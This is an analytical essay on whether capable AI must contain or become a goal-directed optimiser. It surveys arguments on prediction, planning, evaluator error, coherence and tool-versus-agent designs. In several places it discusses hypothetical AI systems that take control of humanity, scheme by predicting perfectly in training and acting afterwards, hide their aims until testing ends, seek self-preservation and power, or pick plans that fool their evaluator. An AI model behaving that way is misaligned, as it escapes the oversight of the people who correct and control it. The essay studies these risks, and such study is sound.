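Language models first learn to predict text, so it matters whether prediction requires an optimiser. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) argues that a superintelligent AI that only answers questions would require one. Yudkowsky was replying to people who proposed such an AI and often said it wouldn't need any goals. He argued that it would need goals to decide how to think, because it would have to plan what to learn and pick good answers out of an enormous number of possible ones. Saying "7:30" when someone asks the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but the answer depends on a highly optimised brain and watch.

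The watch may be a better example for the other side because, like Filan's bottle cap, it is the product of somebody's optimisation but doesn't optimise anything itself.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct Yudkowsky's reasoning as a case against AI that imitates people, and call it the attention director argument:

1. Learning to imitate people means learning to predict what they would do.
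2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. These decisions must serve a goal, which is to make an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to take complete control of humanity first and then use all available resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will realise this and do it.

Cohen and Hutter reject the last two steps. Making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal, so taking over the world is an odd way to pursue it. Their main objection is that the attention director would probably believe its choices affect only the calculation that produces the prediction. It could instead believe that the calculation runs on a physical computer on Earth, and that its choices might affect the outside world before the calculation ends, for example by making the hardware misbehave. But computers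 are built so that this doesn't happen in normal use, so nothing in the attention director's experience would support this more complicated belief. With the simpler belief, it would have no reason to look for a way out.

Cohen and Hutter argue that even if predicting people requires understanding the Earth, including the computer the system runs on, that understanding wouldn't be enough for the attention director to choose between options. An accurate model of the Earth includes what the attention director actually does. To choose, it would also have to predict what would happen if it did something else, which requires extra machinery to connect each option to a change in the computer.

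This rebuttal is about danger. It leaves open whether a very good predictor needs goal-directed attention, so it can't show that learned responses are enough for advanced capability. But even if decisions about attention must serve a goal, nothing in the system has to represent that goal. A practised driver looks in the mirror before changing lanes without first comparing the benefits of looking elsewhere. In an older online discussion, one participant imagined a network that chooses which weather simulations to run, trained with rewards for choices that improve the forecast. Its choices would serve accuracy because training had selected them.

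The same participant doubted that such simple planning would be enough to predict a person doing original research for more than an hour. To predict how someone will solve a hard mathematical problem, the predictor might have to break the problem into parts and decide which are worth working on, and poor choices would lead to a poor prediction. So the argument for a goal-directed part is fairly weak for predicting the next sentence of a news report, but stronger for predicting the result of a month's research.

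*some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022) applies the argument to networks that learn by gradient descent. A predictor makes thousands of decisions per second about which inputs to attend to and which computations to prioritise, and training shapes those decisions to improve accuracy. According to the essay, if the predictor later became able to take over more computers, the natural extension would be to use that ability to improve accuracy too, though this doesn't necessarily follow.

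A commenter objected that if part of a network made a worse prediction now to make later ones easier, it would cause errors and gradient descent would weaken it. The essay's author answered that such a part could predict perfectly throughout training and act only afterwards. The commenter replied that one could equally imagine a network that predicts perfectly throughout training and then outputs only a picture of a paperclip. Both networks fit the training data, so something more is needed to explain why training would produce the scheming one. The commenter also expected an imperfect schemer to appear before a perfect one and to reveal itself by misjudging when training was over. This is a good objection to long-term scheming, but it doesn't rule out a part that pursues accuracy in the current prediction, since gradient descent wouldn't tend to remove it.

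### Imitating people who plan

Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that if an AI can simulate a person working out how to achieve something, then the ability to work out how to achieve things exists somewhere inside the AI. Cohen and Hutter's reply is again mainly about danger. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. If it plans how to manufacture computers by sending emails and making payments, no computers get made unless something carries out the plan, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that the imitator would.

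They also distinguish human planning, which is fairly good but somewhat lazy, from ideal planning, which would use every resource within reach. An AI that imitates people needs at most the human kind. This is reassuring about extreme behaviour, but it supports much of the case for optimisers, because human experts often plan when they face unfamiliar problems. An AI that imitated them well would have to reproduce the results of that planning, and no one has shown that it could do so for very varied problems without planning in some form itself. If it did plan, it would contain an optimiser of roughly human strength, whose goal would depend on whom it was imitating.

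Researchers disagree about how safe this would be. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) replies, in effect, that people are not always benign. An AI that learns from human text may also pick up human goals, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power, and may be able to act faster and on a larger scale than people can.

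### Whether the requirement only moves

The strongest objection to this case is that solutions have to be found before they can be learned. Before anyone could fit a line through (100, 10), somebody had to know that the square root of 100 is 10. The Kingston table needed hours of shortest-path searches, and the arrow-makers relied on generations of selection. Perhaps amortisation only moves the need for a powerful optimiser to an earlier time or to somebody else.

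This seems right as a claim about history, since an optimisation process helped to produce every highly capable system in the examples above. But the conclusion of the standard argument is that the capable system is itself a powerful optimiser, and the way the system was produced doesn't establish that. What we can conclude about the system depends on where its solutions come from.

If the learned responses come from human experts, the experts' ability also limits how good the responses can be. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that even a perfect imitator can perform only as well as its source, and that any advantage it has over people usually comes from speed and consistency. This limit still allows a single system to match good experts in every field. However, advanced capability also includes handling unfamiliar tasks. Experts can provide solutions only to problems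 they have already solved, so for anything new the imitator must extend what it has learned, reproduce the experts' planning or ask them again.

If the solutions come from training on a cost or reward, no expert has to know the answers, and human ability is no longer the limit. The optimiser is then the training process. It may be very powerful in Yudkowsky's sense of hitting a small target, but it only adjusts parameters, and it stops when the developers stop it. The finished model could be a collection of learned responses that doesn't optimise anything, or it could itself be an optimiser (a mesa-optimiser). Millidge thinks this depends largely on whether the network's design allows repeated steps.

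The objection is hardest to answer when new problems keep arriving. An AI that spends a year opening a factory will meet some problems for which nobody prepared an example. In a later discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one participant argued that an advanced AI would need some process that updates its parameters while it works, just as adults keep learning during a project. If that process rewards whatever succeeds, the working system includes its own training process, and therefore an optimiser, even if every response is learned. Developers could keep training separate by retraining the model in the laboratory between versions, but the AI would then be slower to deal with new problems, and the developers would have to supply part of the persistence.

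### Systems that combine the two

Learned responses and search can be combined. Amos calls a model fully amortised if it never evaluates the objective function after training, and semi-amortised if it does, usually to improve its answer step by step. A warm start is a simpler combination, in which a learned function makes the first guess and an ordinary solver improves it. Semi-amortised training usually also takes the later steps into account, so the model learns first guesses that those steps can improve easily. *Iterative Amortized Inference* describes models that refine a solution while processing a task's data in small batches, which helps when there is too much data to process at once.

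A better learned guess leaves less direct optimisation to do, and even a bad guess can help. If the averaging rule starts from the fitted line's estimate of 910 for the square root of 10,000, it gets within 0.001 of the answer in six steps, compared with ten from a first guess of 1. The benefit is larger on a familiar problem. For a = 30, the function with ten examples gives about 5.4545, and a single averaging step improves this to about 5.4773, which is within 0.0001 of the true root.

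Search can improve learned responses in return. In AlphaZero, for example, a learned policy suggests which moves to search, then learns from the results. People also combine the two, as in the maze experiment, and Millidge says they plan less when distracted. Millidge thinks advanced AI will most likely be a hybrid that relies mainly on learned responses, but is very uncertain about this.

A hybrid of this kind would partly support both sides, because learned responses might do 99% of the work in a system that still contains an explicit optimiser. Testing the system without the search would show how much the search contributes, which could differ greatly between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Removing the averaging steps barely affects accuracy for the square root of 30, but for the square root of 10,000, which is 100, it leaves an estimate of 910.

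## The case that powerful optimisers are unrealistic

Some critics argue that nobody could build an optimiser as powerful as the arguments about risk assume. This goes further than claiming that learned responses are enough for advanced capability, since someone can claim that and still accept that a powerful optimiser is possible. Some point out that ideal planning would take an impossible amount of computation. Others argue that a search is only as good as the judgement used to score its plans, or that large neural networks behave too erratically to pursue anything for long.

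### The cost of ideal planning

Marcus Hutter's AIXI shows what an ideal optimiser would have to do. It starts with no knowledge of its environment. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the environment works, and rules out any program whose output conflicts with what it has observed. Then it looks for the policy π that would collect the most reward under the programs that remain:

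π* = argmax Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(π, q), summed over all programs q that fit the history so far.

Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, so shorter programs count for more, as simpler environments do in Legg and Hutter's measure. R(π, q) is the total reward policy π would collect up to some final date if q were the true environment. AIXI takes the action that π* specifies, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

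If only two programs fit the history and one is two bits shorter, AIXI gives the shorter one four times the weight. It would then choose an action that yields a reward of 1 only under the shorter program over an action that yields 3 only under the longer one.

No computer can carry out this calculation. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and there is no general method for determining whether a program that has produced nothing for an hour will ever produce its next output. AIXI would need to know this to decide which programs fit. Limiting the length and running time of the programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but hopeless in practice. About 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs are exactly 100 bits long, roughly the length of a dozen characters of text. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to make one decision.

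Even an agent that knows how its environment works has too many possible plans to compare them all. If a plan has 50 steps and 10 options at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible plans. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ plans per second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to check them all.

These figures rule out exhaustive search, but few planners search exhaustively. If the 50 steps divide into five subgoals of 10 steps each, each subgoal has 10¹⁰ possible plans, which makes 5 × 10¹⁰ in total. A planner checking a billion plans per second, an ordinary rate, would finish in 50 seconds. Even a planner that does not know the right subgoals can reduce the search almost as much. If it has 100 candidates for each of the four intermediate points, it has to search from the start and from each of the 400 candidates. That makes about 4 × 10¹² short plans, which would take a little over an hour to check at the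 same rate.

The saving depends on the parts being nearly independent. If a company spends its whole budget on the first stage of a project, the best plan for the fourth stage is useless. The planner also needs learned heuristics to propose sensible intermediate points, as in Wentworth's account of search. So the number of possible plans shows that a planner needs knowledge as well as computing power. It doesn't show that strong planning is impossible, since chess programs beat every human player even though nobody can compute perfect play.

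### Pseudo-agents

A more careful version of the objection is that real systems may approximate an ideal optimiser without having its dangerous properties. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that utility maximisation is intractable, so every goal-directed thing that physically exists, including people, is at most a "pseudo-agent". This is her term for something that pushes towards particular goals without being a utility maximiser.

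Grace uses thermostats to illustrate something like a spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, and one that also controls the windows is further along. A system near the other end keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. A utility maximiser takes every opportunity that serves its goal, so it has a reason to control almost anything. A pseudo-agent may achieve its goal in many circumstances but still ignore an effective opportunity that it has no tendency to take.

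At the weak end, Grace imagines a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. She also imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They would make strategic plans and forecast the market, but they wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because that isn't part of the pattern of behaviour they were designed to follow.

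The house-tidying machine is plausibly a behavioural optimiser without being an explicit one. It is weaker evidence about advanced capability, which includes unfamiliar tasks, because Grace herself says we shouldn't expect such a machine to pursue its goal reliably in new circumstances. The Walmart system is more relevant to the dispute. A system that makes good strategic plans already compares alternatives. Grace's argument shows that it could stop short of extreme ones, but whether it does depends on what it was trained to do.

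Grace does not claim that all pseudo-agents are safe. She thinks humans may not be very far along the spectrum but already seem enough like utility maximisers to be alarming.

### Selecting the evaluator's mistakes

Searching through more plans helps only if the system can tell which plans are good. Any real evaluator makes mistakes, and a search for the highest-scoring plan tends to select one that the evaluator has overrated.

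Suppose that all the plans are equally good, and that each score contains a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring plan out of 100 will look about 2.5 units better than it is, and the best-scoring plan out of a million about 4.9 units better, so the extra search exaggerates the top score further without finding a better plan.

Real plans differ in quality, so searching through more of them finds better plans, although it also increases how much the top-scoring plan is overestimated. If true quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring plan out of 100 scores about 3.5 on average, of which about 1.8 is real quality and the rest is error. The top-scoring plan out of a million scores about 6.9, of which about 3.4 is real quality.

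The outcome is much worse if the evaluator makes rare but very large mistakes. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is worthless but exploits a fault that adds 20 points to its score. A search through 100 plans has about a 1% chance of including such a plan. A search through a million will include about a hundred of them and will almost always pick one.

Turner argued in 2022 that an agent which searches for the plan its evaluator rates highest has, in effect, a reason to find inputs that fool the evaluator. Among an enormous number of possible plans, some will fool any evaluator people could realistically build. He thought that designers should avoid such agents, and that people do not work this way. For example, someone who cares about being a good friend thinks of things a good friend would do, rather than searching all possible actions for the one they would judge friendliest.

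This is a good argument against one design, in which an unlimited search looks for the plan that a fixed evaluator scores highest. It does not show that strong planning is unrealistic. A system can consider a few hundred sensible plans, pick a good one, test it and revise it. This gives it most of the benefit of search, with much less risk of choosing a bad plan because of an error in its own evaluation. People are capable planners even in Turner's own account of them.

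### Planning experiments in 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 show this effect, and its limits, in simulated robots. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner for a four-legged robot that must reach a goal in a maze. The planner uses a learned world model to predict where a sequence of actions will lead. It starts from random sequences and adjusts them up to 90 times, each time reducing the predicted distance to the goal.

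The researchers saved the simulator's state at 720 points, ran the planned actions, and compared the robot's actual distance from its current target with the predicted distance, both in the world model's internal units. The first 10 adjustments reduced the actual distance from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 adjustments and had risen to 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, so most of the search improved only the predicted result, and the gap between predicted and actual distance nearly doubled.

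Starting with five times as many candidate action sequences at the lowest level of the planner didn't help either. The robot reached the goal in 70% of attempts, compared with 72% before.

Liu and colleagues then trained a network on recorded journeys to propose sequences of actions for a given goal, and used the same world model only to choose among the proposals. Averaged over three separately trained world models, this method succeeded in 78.7% of attempts, compared with 67.6% for the original planner, and needed about an eightieth of the computation. When they used fewer proposals and made five small adjustments to each, success rose to 89.1%. On one of the models, two adjustments worked better than ten or twenty.

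These results do not show that learned responses are better than search in general. When the robot carried out a single proposal without comparing alternatives, it succeeded in 44.7% of attempts. A short search through good candidates raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points, while a long search from poor ones was mostly wasted. On an easier task, moving a cube with a robotic arm, a single proposal always succeeded, so comparing alternatives could not improve the result.

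*Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) shows that a planner can fail even when its predictions are perfect. The planner predicts only five actions ahead and chooses the sequence that ends closest to the goal. The paper proves that such a planner can get stuck forever if the route to the goal first leads away from it.

Their proof uses a curved track on which position s has the coordinates (s, s²). The goal is at s = 2, and the squared distance to it is

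D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)².

At s = −1 this distance is 18. The robot can move forward by at most 0.625 before it plans again, and every move within that range ends further from the goal. A full move raises the squared distance to about 20.5. Staying put therefore scores best, even though the distance would fall to 10 if the robot continued to s = 1. More search would not help, because the planner has already found the plan with the best score.

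The researchers addressed this by giving the planner nearer targets. They looked through recorded journeys for one with a start and end similar to the planner's, then aimed the planner at a point shortly after that journey's start. Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. On every task, two rounds of search towards a nearby target did better than 30 rounds towards the final goal.

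This supports the reply to the plan count, because dividing a long task into short ones made a weak planner much stronger. But both papers come from overlapping teams, which tested small world models in simulators with fixed action limits. The papers are good evidence that extra search is often wasted when the scoring is poor. They are weaker evidence about programming or mathematics, where a system can correct many of its mistaken scores by running a test or checking a proof.

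Not every mistake by an evaluator makes an AI less capable. The robot's planner was less capable because it mispredicted consequences, so its overrated plans failed. But an evaluator can also predict consequences correctly and be wrong about what people want. Suppose the company's AI scores plans by how soon the factory opens, and bribing an official would open it soonest. The plan works, so the mistake makes the AI harmful without making it weak. Kovarik and colleagues' argument about Goodhart's law concerns this second kind of mistake, so evidence that planners overrate their plans in mazes does little to answer it.

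### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, proposed the "hot mess theory" in 2023. It holds that as things become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe as the pursuit of a single goal. If this is true of AI, a very capable system might do harm through blunders rather than determined pursuit of the wrong goal.

His evidence was a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

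Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tried to measure the effect in language models. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the paper's main measure:

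error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. The researchers compare bias to pursuing a wrong goal and variance to an industrial accident.

For example, suppose a program must pass a single test, and a model's code passes in 3 out of 30 attempts. The error is 0.9, of which 0.81 is bias squared and 0.09 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.1. If a better model passes in 27 out of 30 attempts, the error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias squared and 0.09 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.9. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a high value can mean that a model is nearly always right.

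The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models in several sizes. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result;
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

The most consistent result was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers compared longer-than-average attempts at a question with the other attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts. Averaging several answers reduced the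 variance, as expected statistically. Larger reasoning budgets made most of the models slightly more consistent.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed broadly similar patterns, with some exceptions.

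### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to copy steepest descent, an optimisation algorithm that finds the lowest point of a surface by repeatedly taking a small step in the steepest downward direction. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl, much narrower in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 descents from random starting points, then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step, digit by digit, from the current position.

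The researchers tested each network by letting it take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and ended up lower. But size reduced bias much faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

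The experiment is a fairly direct test of behavioural optimisation because it measures whether a network reaches the same place from many starting points. The larger networks were better optimisers by that standard, since their total error was lower. But the experiment provides little evidence about explicit optimisers, because a network can copy each step by learning which step goes with which position, without representing the height of the surface or comparing possible steps.

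Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect incoherence but test neither. One is that language models are dynamical systems, in which each state leads to the next according to some rule, and that they are not optimisers before reinforcement learning. They add that systems which optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means that a system picked at random would almost certainly not optimise a fixed objective, just as a random number between 0 and 1 is almost certainly not exactly a half.

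The other reason is that errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Suppose each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 steps without correction, the total error has a standard deviation of 100. If every step also removes a tenth of the accumulated error, the standard deviation never exceeds about 2.3. So a noisy system can stay on course for a very long time if it can detect how far off it is. An AI that acts in the world often can't undo a mistake, but it can often compensate for one, as a driver does after a wrong turn.

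### The critique and the revision

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticises both the paper's argument and its metric. It answers the "measure zero" claim by quoting a reply from Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4.5: systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Training pushes a system towards whatever the developers reward, rather than picking one at random.

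One of the paper's authors agreed that nearly every interesting property is rare in this sense, and said the point was that developers have to work hard to get any of them. If so, rarity is no special reason to doubt that AI systems will become optimisers, since developers already work hard to make models finish long tasks. The author replied that this work reduces the total error and doesn't target how the error divides into bias and variance. That is true, but anyone asking whether powerful optimisers are realistic should care mostly about the total.

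Similar objections apply to the measure of incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. The essay imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model hardly ever makes a mistake, but it counts as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so even a perfect player's choices would vary from game to game.

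The essay also objects to treating bias as a sign of a wrong goal. The small networks in the steepest-descent experiment had a large bias because they could not do the task, not because they were aiming for something else. And an AI that hid its aims during testing might make only harmless, scattered errors until the tests ended. The author who replied thought such an AI would show bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But a test would reveal this bias only if it gave the AI an opportunity to bring about that outcome.

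One commenter defended the paper's reasoning. An AI with a strong general ability to achieve its goals, but with the wrong goal, should fail consistently, because it would know how to get what it was after. If very capable models fail inconsistently, that is some evidence that they don't work this way. The commenter considered the paper's results extremely weak evidence of this kind, which seems about right.

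Another commenter questioned whether coherence has much to do with danger. Google is probably less coherent now than when it had ten employees, but it can do far more. A civilisation of orcas would be safer beside nematode worms than beside humans, even if the worms were more coherent.

One author accepted part of the criticism, writing that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author named two other kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt are related. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

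Hägele and colleagues replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the revised paper and softened the accompanying blog post. They changed the post's heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", and added that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can measure about hidden or open-ended goals. They also added the word "natively" to the statement that language models are "dynamical systems, not optimizers". The "measure zero" sentence is still in the paper.

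The mistakes of mid-2025 models were less consistent when the models worked for longer, which is still a useful finding. It does not imply that models cannot work for long without making mistakes, and newer models complete much longer tasks.

### How powerful is "sufficiently powerful"?

If a sufficiently powerful optimiser has to be a perfect utility maximiser, it is unrealistic, since AIXI cannot be computed. But all three objections also apply to people. They cannot calculate expected utilities, they misjudge plans, and the raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey tended to rank them as less coherent than simpler creatures. So the objections cannot show that human-level optimisation is out of reach.

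A higher threshold, such as the ability to overpower everyone else, is harder to assess, because the amount of computation available does not set a simple limit on how much optimisation a system can achieve. Finding the best of 10⁵⁰ plans represents about 166 bits of optimisation. A planner that drew 5 × 10¹⁰ complete plans at random would typically reach only about 36 bits. If the task divided neatly into five parts, a planner could examine 10¹⁰ short plans for each part, the same number in total, and reach all 166 bits. Real tasks divide less neatly than this, to an unknown degree.

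Grace says that if a utility maximiser would cause disaster and a rock would not, there is an empirical answer to how much goal-directedness it would take to cause one. Nobody has found that answer, and Kovarik and colleagues leave open whether the optimisation their argument assumes is achievable. The objections give reasons to expect that extra search will often bring diminishing returns, but none establishes a level at which progress must stop. Better planning can also raise the limits researchers have measured. In the maze, Liu and colleagues raised the robot's success rate from 72% to 93.3% on the world model they examined most closely by changing how the planner generated and refined its plans, without changing the world model.

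## Whether developers will build optimisers anyway

According to the argument from competition, developers will build optimisers even if advanced capability does not require them, because optimisers are cheaper, faster or more convenient than the alternatives. The argument depends on how well AI systems with narrow jobs could compete with optimisers.

### General ability from many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that developers would have little practical reason to build a single general agent. People value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. The whole collection could still be general, because developing a new service is itself a service:

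1. Progress in AI lets people automate human tasks one after another.
2. Developing AI consists of human tasks, such as interpreting a request, proposing a design, testing it and monitoring the result.
3. So people can automate AI development as well.
4. Automated development could then supply a system for any task that somebody wants done.

Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services". He intends "comprehensive" to cover as much as "general" does in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

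Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its only job is to turn one text into another, and that job ends once the text is translated. Drexler argues that if developers optimised the translator harder for quality and efficiency, it would use its computation only for translating.

Drexler argues that advanced AI capability does not require a single self-improving agent with open-ended goals. His argument still leaves room for optimisers, since the AI services he describes include systems that search for designs and agents with bounded tasks. He also thinks that somebody will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to.

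Long projects are harder to fit into the services model because, as with the factory, something has to keep returning to the target after each setback. If people do this, they limit the project's speed. If a coordinating service does it, the services together are a behavioural optimiser for as long as the project lasts, even if no single service is. Drexler includes coordination among the services. He accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

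### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes and disputes Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could take the form of a tool. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score best. The tool then shows the answer to a person, while the agent carries out the action. A route planner is therefore both a tool and an explicit optimiser. The dispute over tools and agents is mostly about whether the person or the AI acts, so a world that used only tools could still contain a great deal of search.

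Branwen makes two claims, one about economics and one about learning. The economic claim is that people who approve each action slow everything down. If people's work takes up a share h of the time and the AI's part becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

Suppose a job takes an AI nine hours and a human reviewer one hour. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole job gets only about 9 times faster, and the review now takes up 92% of the time. The faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by dropping the review.

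Human involvement can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. According to Branwen, by around 2007 teams increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Drexler replies that human guidance is part of what makes an application useful, since people know what they want from it. They can also monitor a system without approving each step. The delay from human review matters much more in some uses than in others. It is crippling in high-frequency trading, where firms compete over fractions of a second, but an hour's review adds little to a two-week project.

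The economic claim gives a convincing reason for buyers to want systems that act without approval, but no reason for them to want systems with broad or lasting goals. A trading program, for example, acts without approval but can take only a narrow range of actions. Much useful software, such as spreadsheets, does nothing until somebody uses it.

### Whether agents learn better

Branwen also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it how to learn. A network can learn to choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which new data to collect. Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to design other networks.

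The gain from choosing which data to collect can be very large. Suppose an alloy cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and each test shows only whether it cracks at one temperature. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range will find the threshold to within one degree in 10 tests. A system that tests random temperatures would need about 2,000 tests to narrow the range to an average of one degree.

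However, the rule "test the middle" fits in a line of code and has no goal beyond the measurement. Many of Branwen's examples are like this. When a network gives more weight to one part of a sentence than to another, it makes a choice in some sense, but that is very different from steering events in the world. His examples show that selection at many levels improves learning, but not that the best learner will be an autonomous agent.

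Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof counts every tool as a possible agent, so the best agent could still be one that only communicates. Branwen acknowledges that the extra flexibility makes systems harder to build and can require much more computation in training, though he expects better performance in the end.

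Branwen and Drexler both cite research in which reinforcement learning designs neural networks. Branwen takes this to show that agency makes AI better, while Drexler sees an early case of automated development, whose products need not be agents themselves. Drexler's reading seems right for products that can finish learning before anyone uses them, such as translation software. It fits less well when a system must keep learning while in use.

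### Three reasons to expect planning

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether developers will have strong incentives to build systems that do "agentic planning". He means systems that make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. They don't need an explicit objective function or a goal that outlasts the task, and a system that only writes plans for others does not qualify. He gives three reasons to expect such systems:

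- **Usefulness.** Many tasks that people want done, such as selling a product or running a scientific experiment, seem to require planning or to benefit substantially from it.
- **Available techniques.** Even where a task doesn't require planning, training a planner may be the cheapest way to automate it.
- **By-products of sophistication.** Planning may appear in a sophisticated system that nobody meant to be a planner, and may be hard to prevent.

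Carlsmith makes a claim about necessity only in his point about usefulness, and he hedges it with "or substantially benefit from". His point about techniques starts from tasks that don't need planning. His point about by-products is a version of the argument from training, and concerns what developers will get whether or not they need it.

Carlsmith compares the incentive from available techniques to the market for tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, people will make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. The same could happen with AI if a general agent is cheaper than many separate tools. Suppose, with invented figures, that each specialised tool costs $1 million to develop, while a general agent costs $100 million plus $10,000 to adapt it to each task. The agent is cheaper once there are more than

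100,000,000 ÷ (1,000,000 − 10,000) ≈ 101 tasks.

If automated development reduced the cost of a tool to $100,000, as a supporter of Drexler might hope, the agent would be cheaper only above about 1,100 tasks. But the same automation would probably make agents cheaper to train too, so either option could end up cheaper.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on the usefulness of planners, and says it would be a substantial comfort if they were not uniquely useful. He is cautious about this argument, since he thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of what is going on that driving might have seemed to need.

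Separate tools can also together form a planner. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and the last divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of the four has the goal of raising earnings, but together they plan and act to raise them, as their designers intended. A company could therefore adopt Drexler's design and still end up with an optimiser. The design would still let the company inspect each part, or have people do the judging.

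### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want developers to build "Scientist AI" instead, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest using it to help scientists, to check what AI agents propose to do, and to support research on safer superintelligent systems.

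*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. Before training, a program would rewrite most ordinary text as a record of who claimed what. The predictor would then treat a statement of someone's goals as a fact to explain, and would be less likely to adopt those goals. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

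The predictor could also act as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor compares the chance of harm with and without it, and the system withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm rise by more than a set amount. For example, if answering raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the log-odds rise by

ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) − ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 2.3.

With a limit of 1, the system would not answer.

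It is doubtful whether such a system could compete with agents. Opening a factory takes more than prediction, and the 2025 paper itself says that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute". Bengio and colleagues put any agency that a task needs into a surrounding program, which people can inspect and the predictor can check. This makes the system more useful but also makes the whole system an agent. If the surrounding program compares plans by their predicted results, it is an explicit optimiser too.

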